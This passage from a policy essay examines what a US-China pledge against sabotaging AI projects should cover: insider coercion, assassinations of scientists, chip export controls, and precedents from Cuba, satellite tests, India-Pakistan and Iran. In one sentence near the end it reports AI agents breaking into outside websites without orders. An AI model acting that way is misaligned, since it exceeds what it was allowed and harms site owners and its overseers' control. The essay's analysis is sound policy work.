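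States can also use border control to coerce people. From 2018 to 2021 China kept two American siblings, Cynthia and Victor Liu, from leaving while it sought the return of their father, a former bank official accused of fraud. A government could similarly pressure a researcher abroad by barring her child from leaving until she copied a file or spoiled a training run. The reports on China's new family rule describe it as a measure against leaks and don't suggest it would be used this way. But a pledge that exempted everything a state does at its own border would allow such coercion.

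### Hiring, bribing and threatening insiders

Hiring a rival's researchers openly may do more damage than refusing them visas. Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to AI experts at other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. Meta also bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion, before Beijing ordered it to undo the deal. Losing its best engineer this way may set a laboratory back by months, but she chose to leave, and the laboratory still has its code and machines. Calling such hiring sabotage would give governments a veto over where people work.

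An insider who stays can steal secrets or help with sabotage. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. This was espionage, because he copied files and left Google's systems working. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant was sabotage, because it broke centrifuges. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get Stuxnet into the plant, which had no internet connection. If so, the engineer shares responsibility for the damage, though how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program is still disputed.

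No public case shows a state using an insider to ruin an AI training run. But in 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model, which he did without any spy agency's help. The company said press claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated, and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

Coercing an insider crosses the line under the test of means because it puts a foreign government inside the project. The employee's password is genuine, but her employer gave it to her for her job and never agreed to let anyone else direct how she used it. An intelligence officer who threatens her into altering the training data has entered the system without permission, just as he would have with a stolen password. The same is true if he pays her, since she can't consent on her employer's behalf. Refusing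 a visa doesn't cross the line under this test, because the government neither enters the applicant's laboratory nor gives orders to anyone who works there.

The same distinction applies to the orders a government gives its own citizens. The US government may order an American engineer to quit a Chinese factory, but ordering him to delete the factory's files as he leaves would be sabotage.

### Killing scientists

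Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists, three with bombs and one with a gun. In November 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work, was shot dead. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially admit to these attacks. In June 2025, Israel killed at least 14 more scientists during its open war with Iran and acknowledged doing so.

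Israel's ambassador to France told The Associated Press that the 2025 killings had set Iran back by years. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, said strikes could not destroy knowledge built up over decades. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites in the same month. Iran sped up enrichment after Fakhrizadeh's death and within five months was making its most highly enriched uranium yet, but his specialty was weapons, so enrichment is a poor measure of how much his death set back the program.

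The MAIM escalation ladder does not include killing researchers. If breaking a cooling pump is sabotage, it would be strange to classify murdering an engineer as something milder. The test of means also omits such killings, because it refers only to another state's systems, goods and territory. Killing a Chinese researcher at a conference in Dubai involves none of these, unless a person counts as part of a system, so the test should also mention people.

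### A clause on people

| Act | Means, with people added | Effect | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barring citizens from a rival's project | Not met | Met if the project can't replace them | Disputed | Not met |
| Refusing visas | Not met | Unknown, and it may help the rival | Disputed | Not met |
| Suspending foreigners' access to a model | Not met | Met for projects that rely on it | Disputed | Met if the supplier can do it again |
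| Hiring openly | Not met | Met if the project can't replace them | Usually not met, because the employer wants the skills | Not met |
| Coercing an insider to alter data | Met | Met if the change does harm | Met if the aim is to delay the project | Met until the insider acts |
| Killing a researcher | Met | Met, though the delay is hard to measure | Met if the aim is to delay the project | Already used |

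A clause could name people directly:

> Neither state, nor anyone acting for it, will kill, injure, abduct, threaten or detain a person because of that person's work on the other state's AI projects, or do any of these things to a relative to put pressure on that person. Neither will pay, deceive or pressure anyone into altering or damaging those projects from inside. Each state may still refuse entry to foreigners, restrict its own citizens' work and travel, hire openly and prosecute crimes, but not to pressure anyone into acting against the other state's projects.

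The clause protects a category of people rather than a list of named individuals. A list would be easier to enforce but could help an assassin identify targets. The UN Security Council put Fakhrizadeh and another Iranian scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, on a public sanctions list in 2007. Abbasi-Davani survived a bomb in 2010 and died in the Israeli attacks of 2025. There is no evidence that the killers needed the list, but AI companies would have reason to keep their best researchers off such a list.

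Under this wording, both governments could keep paid informants who only passed on information, unless the separate clause on model weights applied. The governments would have to stop recruiting people by threat, even for ordinary spying. A wartime exception for data centers shouldn't extend to civilian researchers, because the laws of war protect civilians who take no direct part in the fighting.

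The exception for a state's own citizens would let a state restrict people even if they work for a rival's companies. In March 2026 Chinese officials questioned two of Manus's founders about possible violations of investment rules and barred them from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Washington might object that the founders were working for an American company by then, but Beijing would call it a domestic investigation of Chinese citizens. The exception would allow the investigation, and China is unlikely to sign a stricter pledge.

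The right to prosecute is the easiest part to abuse, since a government that wanted to hold a foreign researcher could charge her with spying. In June 2026 Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst. Washington says the detention is improper, and Beijing says it suspects him of breaking Chinese law, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A pledge could require each side to tell the other within four days when it detains one of its AI researchers or bars one from leaving, and to state the charge. The 1980 consular convention between the United States and China already sets that limit for reporting arrests. This requirement would not prevent a false charge, but the researcher's government would know where she was and could object before anyone had much time to pressure her.

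## China's argument that chip controls are containment

Chinese officials say that U.S. technology limits are containment, an attempt to stop their country's development. A pledge that leaves both states free to restrict trade would not cover these limits, which are what China has complained about most. If the officials are right, an American promise not to sabotage Chinese AI would still allow the main thing the United States already does to hold it back.

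### What Chinese officials have said

On March 6, 2023, Xi Jinping told business representatives and political advisers in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", in a translation RTHK (2023) took from Xinhua. Xi usually avoids such complaints in public, according to McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a ‘containment’ strategy that poses ‘unprecedented, severe challenges’*. McDonald opens by asking whether the United States is out to "sabotage" China and answers that Chinese leaders think so, but the word is McDonald's, not Xi's.

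The Chinese text in Wenhui Bao (2023) shows that Xi was looking back over the five years since the Communist Party's 2017 congress. The chip controls came only at the end of that period. His complaint covered much more than chips, and a pledge about AI could address only part of it.

Xi applied the charge to technology when he met Joe Biden near San Francisco that November. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), he objected to export controls, investment screening and unilateral sanctions. He said that "stifling China's technological progress" was a move to contain the country and deprive its people of "their right to development", and he asked for tangible steps to lift the sanctions. Biden replied, in the same account, that the United States did not seek to contain or suppress China's development. According to ChinaTalk's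 *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*, Biden had presented the technology limits as a security need, and Xi did not accept that this was the real reason.

China had made a similar argument in a general statement on AI a month earlier. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the global AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States, but China announced it a day after Washington tightened the chip controls. Global Times reported that the Commerce Ministry demanded that same week that Washington drop the new limits at once.

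The initiative, China's main statement on how states should treat one another's AI, offers little to a drafter worried about hacking. It condemns theft and tampering only when they involve personal information, and it doesn't mention break-ins at AI developers or damage to their training runs. It gives more attention to refusals to supply than to any other hostile act.

### The case for calling it containment

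The argument starts from the claim that development is a right. In 1986 the United Nations General Assembly declared that every person and all peoples have a right to development, and that states should cooperate to remove obstacles to it. The United States cast the only vote against. AI has uses in medicine, climate research and most other parts of an economy, so a country that cannot get enough computing power loses civilian benefits as well as military ones. The Cairo Review complains that the designers of the controls almost never acknowledge the civilian benefits.

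The controls also depend mainly on who the customer is. A Chinese drug company that wants to rent a large number of advanced chips in Malaysia falls under the November 2026 rule because it is headquartered in China, even if it sells nothing to any military. The rule applies without proof that a particular customer is dangerous.

Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that he now wanted as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. He gave no date or condition for ending the policy, so a Chinese reader could fairly take the aim to be a permanent lead.

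The change matters more as time passes. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before, and the best chip China may buy is two generations old. Under a sliding scale the limit rises with the technology, so the best chip is always four times as fast as the best permitted one. If the limit stays where it is, then after n more generations the best chip is

2^(2 + n)

times as fast. After three generations that is 32 times. A buyer under a fixed limit falls further behind every year, although nobody takes anything away from it. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from a Washington research group with no reason to flatter Beijing, described the October 2022 rules as "designed to freeze" China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

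### The American reply, and the record

U.S. officials deny nearly all of this. The day after Xi's speech in March 2023, State Department spokesman Ned Price said that American policy was not about containing China, suppressing it or holding it back. Sullivan answered more fully that April, in a speech published by The American Presidency Project. He called the controls "tailored measures" and rejected Beijing's term for them, a "technology blockade". He said they covered a narrow slice of technology that could "tilt the military balance" and applied to a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. He added that U.S.-China trade had set a record the year before.

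The evidence on China's economy as a whole favors Sullivan. Most trade went on as before, and Xi reported average growth of 5.2% a year over the five years in question in the same speech in which he complained of containment. If "containment" means stopping China's development, the United States has not contained China, and the chip controls alone could not.

On advanced AI, Beijing has the stronger argument. Price denied that the policy was about holding China back, but that is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's speech six months earlier, in which he called for the largest possible lead. The United States could extend its lead by advancing faster, and Sullivan did talk at length about investing at home, but he made the remark while discussing export controls. Washington has also widened the controls since 2022, adding chips, memory, manufacturing tools and rented computing.

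In January 2026, however, BIS began to consider sales of chips with more than four times the 2022 performance limit, which is evidence against a settled plan to keep China at that limit. A Chinese official could reply that Washington alone decided to raise the limit and could lower it again, as it did with Nvidia's H20.

China's weakest argument is its appeal to a right to development. The 1986 declaration isn't binding, and a duty to cooperate on development doesn't imply a duty to sell a particular product. The International Court of Justice also held in *Nicaragua v. United States* that customary law doesn't generally oblige a state to keep trading. If the right to development did require such sales, China would have to sell rare earths to American arms makers, which it refuses to do.

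### China's own export controls

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and has used this position much as Washington has used its position in chips.

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths.

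China went much further that October. It added controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese material, as the United States had long done with chips. The Commerce Ministry's notice required licenses for certain foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review case by case any exports meant for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. The ministry defended the controls as a lawful way to protect national security and denied that they were a ban, in terms similar to those Sullivan had used to defend the American controls.

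After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade restrictions on listed companies to thousands of their subsidiaries. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported that on November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension, but only until January 10, 2027. The license requirement for the first seven elements and a ban on sales of several minerals to American military users stayed in force throughout.

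The Global AI Governance Initiative opposes coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, and it makes no exception for retaliation. Chinese officials can correctly say that Washington acted first on chips, but a Chinese license requirement aimed at advanced chips and military AI would still disrupt that supply chain. If export controls count as sabotage, they would count when China imposes them as well.

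### Silence in September, protest in November

By the time Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments had almost stopped mentioning the chip controls in their public accounts of the talks. The Korea Times found no direct mention of them in either side's early summaries. U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the American side had ruled out negotiating over national security controls.

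This was a large change. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on safety to the removal of the chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials. Xi had also raised the controls regularly with Biden. Kyle Chan attributed the change mainly to China's growing confidence in its own chip industry. The consultant Paul Triolo thought domestic politics also played a part, since neither government wanted to be seen making concessions. If he is right, the two sides may have discussed the controls and left them out of the summary.

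Some Chinese experts had already stopped demanding an end to the controls as a condition for cooperation on AI safety. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University criticizes Washington for viewing AI in terms of "technological containment". Yet she calls for talks on AI safety and channels for reporting serious incidents, without asking for chips in return. Xiao doesn't speak for the government, but the agenda she proposed in June resembles what the two presidents agreed to in September.

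China repeated the charge on November 17, the day after Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the measure "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

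A week later, the same ministry could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire. Instead, it extended the suspension until January 27. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce. Beijing may be keeping the ban in reserve for the tariff negotiations.

### A settled demand or a bargaining position

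China's demand that the controls be lifted appears to be negotiable rather than a fixed condition for cooperation on AI. In September, China agreed to an incident channel and a dialogue even though nearly all of the controls remained. It also limited purchases of the H200 after Washington allowed them.

Beijing can sincerely object to chip controls as containment and still decline to buy when Washington relaxes them, because buying would restore the dependence that made the controls hurt. Its complaint may be less about missing chips than about an American official being able to decide, from year to year, which chips China gets.

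China's demands seem to have changed. In 2023 and 2024 it wanted the United States to remove controls, but by late 2026 it objected mainly to new ones. Triolo says Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the understanding reached in Busan. China Books Review's *Before parity*, a commentary written before the presidents' May 2026 summit, predicted that China would see stricter chip controls as such a violation. The November statements fit this reading. A freeze on new controls is easier to negotiate than the repeal of existing ones, though Washington has now shown that it doesn't think it agreed to a freeze.

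### The Budapest Memorandum's clause on economic coercion

Governments have ruled out some forms of economic pressure in a security pledge before. In December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine and parallel texts with Belarus and Kazakhstan, all three of which were giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. The three powers promised not to use force against these countries, and to refrain from "economic coercion designed to subordinate to their own interest" the exercise of a country's sovereign rights and thus "to secure advantages of any kind".

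In 2013 Belarus said that U.S. sanctions broke this promise. The U.S. embassy in Minsk answered that Washington took the memorandum seriously but that it was not legally binding. The embassy said the sanctions were meant to protect human rights and stop the spread of dangerous weapons, not to gain an advantage for the United States.

This answer was reasonable for Belarus, but it wouldn't work for chips. The sanctions did press Belarus to change how it governed itself, so the embassy had to rely on the clause's words about advantage. With chips, Washington has openly sought an advantage, the largest possible lead, but it hasn't offered to lift the controls if China changes some policy, so it is less clear that Washington is coercing China into a decision. Under a clause copied from Budapest, American lawyers would say that refusing to sell without making a demand is not coercion, while Chinese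 lawyers would say that keeping a country behind takes away its choice about how to develop.

The clearest case of economic coercion under the Budapest wording came from Russia. In August 2013, Russian customs held up Ukrainian goods at the border, and an adviser to President Vladimir Putin warned of tighter checks if Ukraine signed a trade agreement with the European Union. Russia made a demand, imposed a penalty and stood to gain. By this standard, China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 come closer to coercion than the chip controls do, because China suspended them in a deal in which Washington suspended one of its own rules.

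Nobody enforced the clause against Russia or ruled on Belarus's complaint. The memorandum provides only for consultation when a question arises. Seven months after the customs dispute, Russia annexed Crimea and broke the more important promise not to use force.

### What follows if a pledge accepts the charge

A pledge forbidding economic coercion would satisfy China's complaint in principle, but the United States would probably not sign it, since administrations of both parties have kept the chip controls and Congress wants more of them.

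If Washington signed, either side could declare the pledge broken on the first day. China could cite the US chip controls, and the United States could cite China's licensing requirements for seven rare earths. Exempting measures already in force would not help for long. Washington has tightened its chip policy in some way every year since 2022, so there would probably be a new accusation within a year.

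An accusation like this could weaken the other promises. If a Chinese official believes a chip rule has already broken the pledge, sabotaging an American training run may seem like a proportionate response. When Belarus agreed to host Russian nuclear weapons in 2023, its foreign ministry cited years of Western pressure, including sanctions. Belarus's dependence on Russia explains that decision better than the sanctions do, but Western pressure gave the government a way to justify it.

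A pledge that leaves out trade altogether has a different problem. Washington could keep its most effective way of slowing Chinese AI, while Beijing, which has no similar control over the chips American developers use, would give up hacking and tampering. The United States would also have to hold back its own capable hackers, which supporters of MAIM think would be giving up a great deal. But China might still think the pledge required nothing of the United States. An American offer to renounce covert operations that Washington has never admitted to will not impress Beijing, because it can count the chips that export controls stop it from buying.

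The chip controls also make the pledge harder to keep. *Before parity* argues that the further behind China believes it is, the greater its incentive for sabotage. If so, each new control raises the penalty needed to make China keep the pledge, and American officials who want both strict controls and a reliable pledge face a tradeoff.

Giving China something other than chips could offset some of this. *Before parity* suggests offering highly controlled access to Anthropic's Mythos model in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would use the model to test the software of important Chinese firms for security flaws. That would be a real benefit, but the firms might not want American engineers looking through their code for weaknesses. The U.S. government, which cut off all foreigners' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June, might not allow it either.

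A more modest solution would follow the change in what China asks for. The two governments could leave export controls out of the pledge and add a separate statement about new ones:

> Before either state adopts a new restriction on goods, software or computing power for the other's AI projects, it will give 30 days' notice and, if asked, discuss its reasons. Neither state has to withdraw or delay the restriction because the other objects.

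China would get advance warning and a hearing, and the United States would remain free to act. The statement would cover rare earths on the same terms, so American manufacturers would also have some time to prepare. BIS would object that a month's notice lets Chinese buyers stockpile whatever the bureau is about to restrict. A shorter notice period would reduce the stockpiling but make the offer less valuable to Beijing.

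## Earlier pledges and the acts their wording left out

Governments often promise to give up one kind of hostile act while continuing others, so a pledge that leaves out export controls would not be unusual. Four earlier promises, about Cuba, satellites, nuclear plants and Iran, give some idea of which omissions matter and whether a promise with large gaps is still worth having.

### Kennedy's assurance against invading Cuba

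In October 1962 the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy had sent the U.S. Navy to stop more weapons from arriving. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, settled the crisis largely by letter. Khrushchev asked for much more than he got, as the excerpts published by the State Department's Office of the Historian show.

On October 26 Khrushchev asked the United States to declare that it would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who meant to. The next day he asked it to respect Cuba's borders and sovereignty, stay out of its internal affairs, and restrain anyone planning an attack from American soil. Kennedy answered the first letter, offering to "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba" once the United Nations had arrangements in place to confirm that the weapons were gone and would stay out. When Khrushchev accepted on October 28, he described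 the offer as a promise of "no attack, no invasion", although Kennedy had not written "attack".

Reporters noticed the difference and asked on November 20 how far the promise went. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, told them to reread his opening statement, which said that the United States would not give up its "political, economic, and other efforts" against subversion from Cuba. He called these efforts very different from an intent to invade. He also pointed out that Cuba had not let UN inspectors in, so his conditions were unmet. In December Khrushchev asked for the commitments to be written down and registered with the UN. That never happened, and a later American memo in the same collection calls the understanding "implicit" and "never formally buttoned down".

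The "other efforts" included sabotage. On June 19, 1963, the administration approved a new sabotage program against Cuba. The next day the director of the CIA, John McCone, suggested that the agency give a briefing every two weeks to the committee that oversaw covert operations, and the committee agreed (National Security Archive, *Minutes of Meeting of the Special Group, 20 June 1963* (1963)). The CIA's proposal had listed electric power, oil refineries, transport and factories as targets. Officials planned two or three hit-and-run raids a month from mid-July, along with support for Cuban exile groups based outside the United States, and wanted to hide every possible trace of American involvement (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum for the Record* (1963)). *Memorandum from Hurwitch to the Special Group, undated*, a proposal to fund one such group, uses the phrase "non-attributable support".

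Secretary of State Dean Rusk favored the program but was uneasy about the raids, which he wanted to present as retaliation for Cuban subversion in Latin America. Kennedy knew what was happening, since the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, November 14* (1963) lists him as present at a review of the Cuban program ten days before his death. The embargo also continued, and Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, soon asked how effective the "economic denial program" was, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

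None of this was an invasion, so it did not break Kennedy's promise as he had worded it. Khrushchev had asked on October 27 for a promise to stay out of Cuba's internal affairs, which would have ruled out the raids. The CIA carried out only five raids before the U.S. government suspended its sabotage in January 1964. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the Bureau of Inter-American Affairs* says the raids had probably done more good than harm for U.S. policy toward Cuba and that the decision to stop rested mainly on broader concerns.

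The United States has not invaded Cuba in the 64 years since, though the assurance is only one possible reason. An invasion would have been bloody, Soviet troops stayed on the island, and from 1965 the United States was fighting a large war in Vietnam. But even with a large gap in it, the assurance helped end the crisis, because it helped Khrushchev withdraw the missiles without seeming to abandon Cuba. The Nixon administration privately reaffirmed the assurance in 1970.

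The U.S. assurance against invading Cuba may not last much longer. Early in 2026 the United States imposed a fuel embargo on Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that supplied it with fuel, according to Anews' *Russia, China remain committed to nuclear testing moratorium* (2026). In November it sanctioned Cuban oil tankers and shipping companies, and Trump said he would "certainly consider" a short military operation (The Rio Times' *Trump Puts a Timeline on Cuba Action*). CBS News' *U.S. military lays groundwork for potential action around Cuba* cites an internal Army message that some units might be needed in 90 to 120 days. *Trump weighing air assault on Cuba involving thousands of troops* (Ashalem de Andres, 2026) reported on November 30 that neither Trump nor the Pentagon had authorized an attack. An assurance against invasion permits a fuel embargo, as it did the raids of 1963.

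### The 2022 pledge on anti-satellite tests

On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris committed the United States "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to its target without first entering orbit. Five months earlier, Russia had used one to destroy an old Soviet satellite. The satellite broke into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their docked spacecraft.

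The commitment covers only destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The United States may still build and keep these missiles, and may test them by firing one close to a satellite without hitting it. The commitment also doesn't apply to satellites that ram others in orbit, or to lasers, radio jammers and hacking. Read literally, it would even let the United States shoot down a Chinese satellite in a war, since that would not be a test.

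In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to commit not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. By late 2023, 37 states had made the commitment, most of them members of the European Union. Four countries have destroyed a satellite with such a missile. Of these, only the United States has made the commitment. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

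Russia objected that the resolution left states free to develop, produce and keep anti-satellite weapons. China called it unfair because a country that had finished its own tests gave up little by ending them and would keep its advantage over countries that had not finished theirs. Both preferred a treaty they had proposed in 2008, which would ban weapons in space and the use of force against satellites. The United States answered that their treaty would let a state build and stockpile ground-based missiles for attacking satellites, and that it included no way to verify compliance. Each side had proposed a ban that allowed it to keep the weapons it cared about.

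The objections are accurate, but they don't show that the pledge was useless. Debris endangers every country's satellites for years, including the attacker's, and the pledge covers the tests that produce the most of it. No country is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after Harris announced it. That is weak evidence of success, because these tests were already rare and the countries most likely to conduct one had not made the pledge. Meanwhile, countries kept competing in other anti-satellite weapons. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites, which Russia denied. An older treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, but the 2022 pledge does not cover them.

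### India, Pakistan and the yearly lists

On December 31, 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement on nuclear installations. For several years Pakistan had feared an Indian air strike on its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, like the Israeli strike that destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Each country agreed not to directly or indirectly undertake, encourage or take part in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations.

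This verb is much broader than "invade" or "test". It covers a bomb, a saboteur on the staff and a computer worm, though the drafters can hardly have had a worm in mind. The word "encouraging" covers help to a third party, which Kennedy's assurance did not. The agreement protects only nuclear installations, which it defines as reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other place that holds nuclear fuel or significant amounts of radioactive material. Each side must also give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations by January 1 every year.

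The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations doesn't protect other targets, such as air bases, dams and ordinary power stations. It doesn't forbid spying on the installations, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. It bans only actions "aimed at" causing damage, which excludes accidents. In March 2022 India launched a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile carried no warhead and hit nothing important, but even if it had landed on a reactor, India could have said that nobody had aimed it there.

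The two countries first exchanged lists in 1992, and each reportedly left out one enrichment plant. They have exchanged lists every January since, including after the 1999 war in Kargil and the air strikes of 2019, and neither is known to have attacked a listed site.

The fighting of May 2025 came closest to testing the agreement. Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons and one at Sargodha, a few miles from the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is widely believed to store some of those weapons. Rumors spread that India had hit the hills too. An Indian air marshal denied it and thanked the reporter who asked for telling him about the nuclear installation there, which he said he had not known about. The International Atomic Energy Agency said it had no sign of a radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility.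 An independent analyst later pointed to what looked like an impact mark on one of the hillsides in a satellite photograph, though that does not establish what the intended target was.

The air marshal was probably joking, but his answer was a good legal defense. If Pakistan had never listed a site at Kirana Hills, India could say that it could not have deliberately targeted a nuclear installation there. Only the two governments know what the lists contain. Pakistan also accused India of damaging a hydroelectric project's dam in the same fighting. India denied this, and the agreement would not have protected the dam in any case.

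India and Pakistan exchanged lists again on January 1, 2026, less than eight months after the ceasefire. They have other reasons not to bomb each other's reactors, since fallout could drift back across the border and both have nuclear weapons. But the agreement removes one way a limited war could escalate by mistake, because a general who has a reactor's coordinates can plan strikes that avoid it.

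### The Algiers Accords and Case A/30

Iran held 52 Americans hostage until January 1981, when Algeria brokered the Algiers Accords to secure their release. In the first paragraph, the United States pledged that its policy was and would remain "not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs". This is the broadest of the four promises because it covers indirect and political action and isn't limited to any weapon or type of target. But the accords don't define "intervene" or "internal affairs".

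The rest of the deal was far more specific, with sums of money, escrow accounts and deadlines. The two governments carried out most of it. Iran freed the hostages the next day, and the United States released billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. A tribunal in The Hague has since dealt with nearly 4,000 claims, mostly about money and property.

In 1996 Iran filed Case A/30 with the same tribunal, claiming that the United States had broken its non-intervention pledge through covert action and sanctions. Congress had reportedly set aside about $18 million for covert action against the Iranian government, and the United States had banned nearly all trade with Iran.

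The United States has good arguments from the text that its pledge did not bar sanctions. In a separate provision of the accords, it agreed to revoke the trade sanctions it had imposed since the hostage-taking in November 1979, and a drafter who wanted to bar future ones could have done so there. The International Court of Justice also held in the Nicaragua case that a trade embargo was not intervention under customary law. Iran could reply that "politically" must add something to "militarily", and that sanctions meant to weaken a government are a political act.

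Iran has a stronger argument on covert action, because paying people to undermine a foreign government is close to what most people mean by intervention. An American lawyer might still say that the United States promised only what its "policy" would be, and that the promise restated a duty it already had. More than twenty years after Iran filed the case, the tribunal had not decided it.

The promise seems to have restrained the United States very little. If the usual attribution of Stuxnet is right, the United States helped wreck Iranian centrifuges in the late 2000s. It openly bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war against Iran in 2026. The word "militarily" covers bombing on almost any reading, so the later breaches can't be blamed on the wording. But for the first three decades, the lack of a definition helped Washington because it never had to say whether it was keeping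 the promise.

### Narrow verbs, narrow targets and undefined words

Defining the banned act narrowly seems to weaken a pledge more than defining the protected target narrowly, because the government that makes the pledge can pursue the same aim by another method. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, but the CIA could still attack its power stations and refineries by other means. Harris promised not to test one kind of anti-satellite missile, but satellites were still exposed to jammers, lasers and use of the missile itself.

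A pledge with a narrow target can still protect that target completely. The agreement forbids damaging a Pakistani reactor by any method, so it is enough for a country that fears most for its reactors, even though it leaves out dams. The protection is weaker when the target depends on something the pledge doesn't cover. A reactor that loses outside power relies on backup generators to keep its fuel cool, so an attack on the grid could endanger it. The two countries could then dispute whether the attack was "aimed at" the reactor.

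Undefined words cause trouble later than the other two. "Intervene" suited both governments in 1981 because each could interpret it in its own way, and they might not have reached a deal if Algeria had insisted on a definition. The "economic coercion" clause in the Budapest Memorandum had the same problem. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking was unusual because it was fairly clear about the method and the kind of information covered. But whether a theft broke the promise depended on the thief's purpose, which outsiders could rarely establish.

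Purpose clauses sometimes work. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre's study of why limits on weapons hold or collapse, describes the ban on blinding lasers as a success so far. That ban applies to lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever their power. But an army has little use for blinding an enemy soldier when it can shoot him, and a laser's design gives some evidence of its purpose. Stolen trade secrets, by contrast, are useful to whoever takes them and give no evidence of why they were taken.

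### The case for a narrow promise

Some would say these promises work because they leave some acts out. Everyone would know if American troops landed in Cuba or a missile blew up a satellite. A government can't commit such an act gradually or explain it away, so it knows in advance that a breach will have consequences. By contrast, few people could say on what day the United States first broke its promise not to intervene politically in Iran, so there was never a moment when breaking it began to have consequences.

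The Council on Foreign Relations' *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* recounts that Kennedy made Khrushchev two offers on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Only one became public at once. In the other, he privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. They were gone by the following April. The promise was secret and unwritten, but both sides could count missiles and the meaning of "withdraw" was clear.

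Lamberth and Scharre lend this argument some support. They think simple rules help adversaries coordinate, and that limits a country might break by accident are hard to keep. Germany and Britain held back from bombing cities at the start of the Second World War. That restraint ended after German bombers strayed off course and hit central London in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. A broad pledge on AI would be easier to break by accident than a narrow one. OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites in 2026 without orders. If a government's AI agents altered files at a Chinese developer in the same way, that would violate a ban on all alteration but not a ban on bombing.

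But the simple rules that Lamberth and Scharre recommend need not be narrow. They find that countries have generally complied better in wartime with complete bans on a weapon than with rules that allow it in some circumstances. Bans on land mines and chemical weapons have worked fairly well because they allow no use at all. The rules on submarines and bombing, which allowed only some attacks, worked badly.

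The history of poison gas shows the danger of narrow wording. Before the First World War, governments had outlawed gas only when it was released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, German troops opened canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it toward the enemy, which the rule technically allowed. Firing the same gas in shells would clearly have broken the rule.

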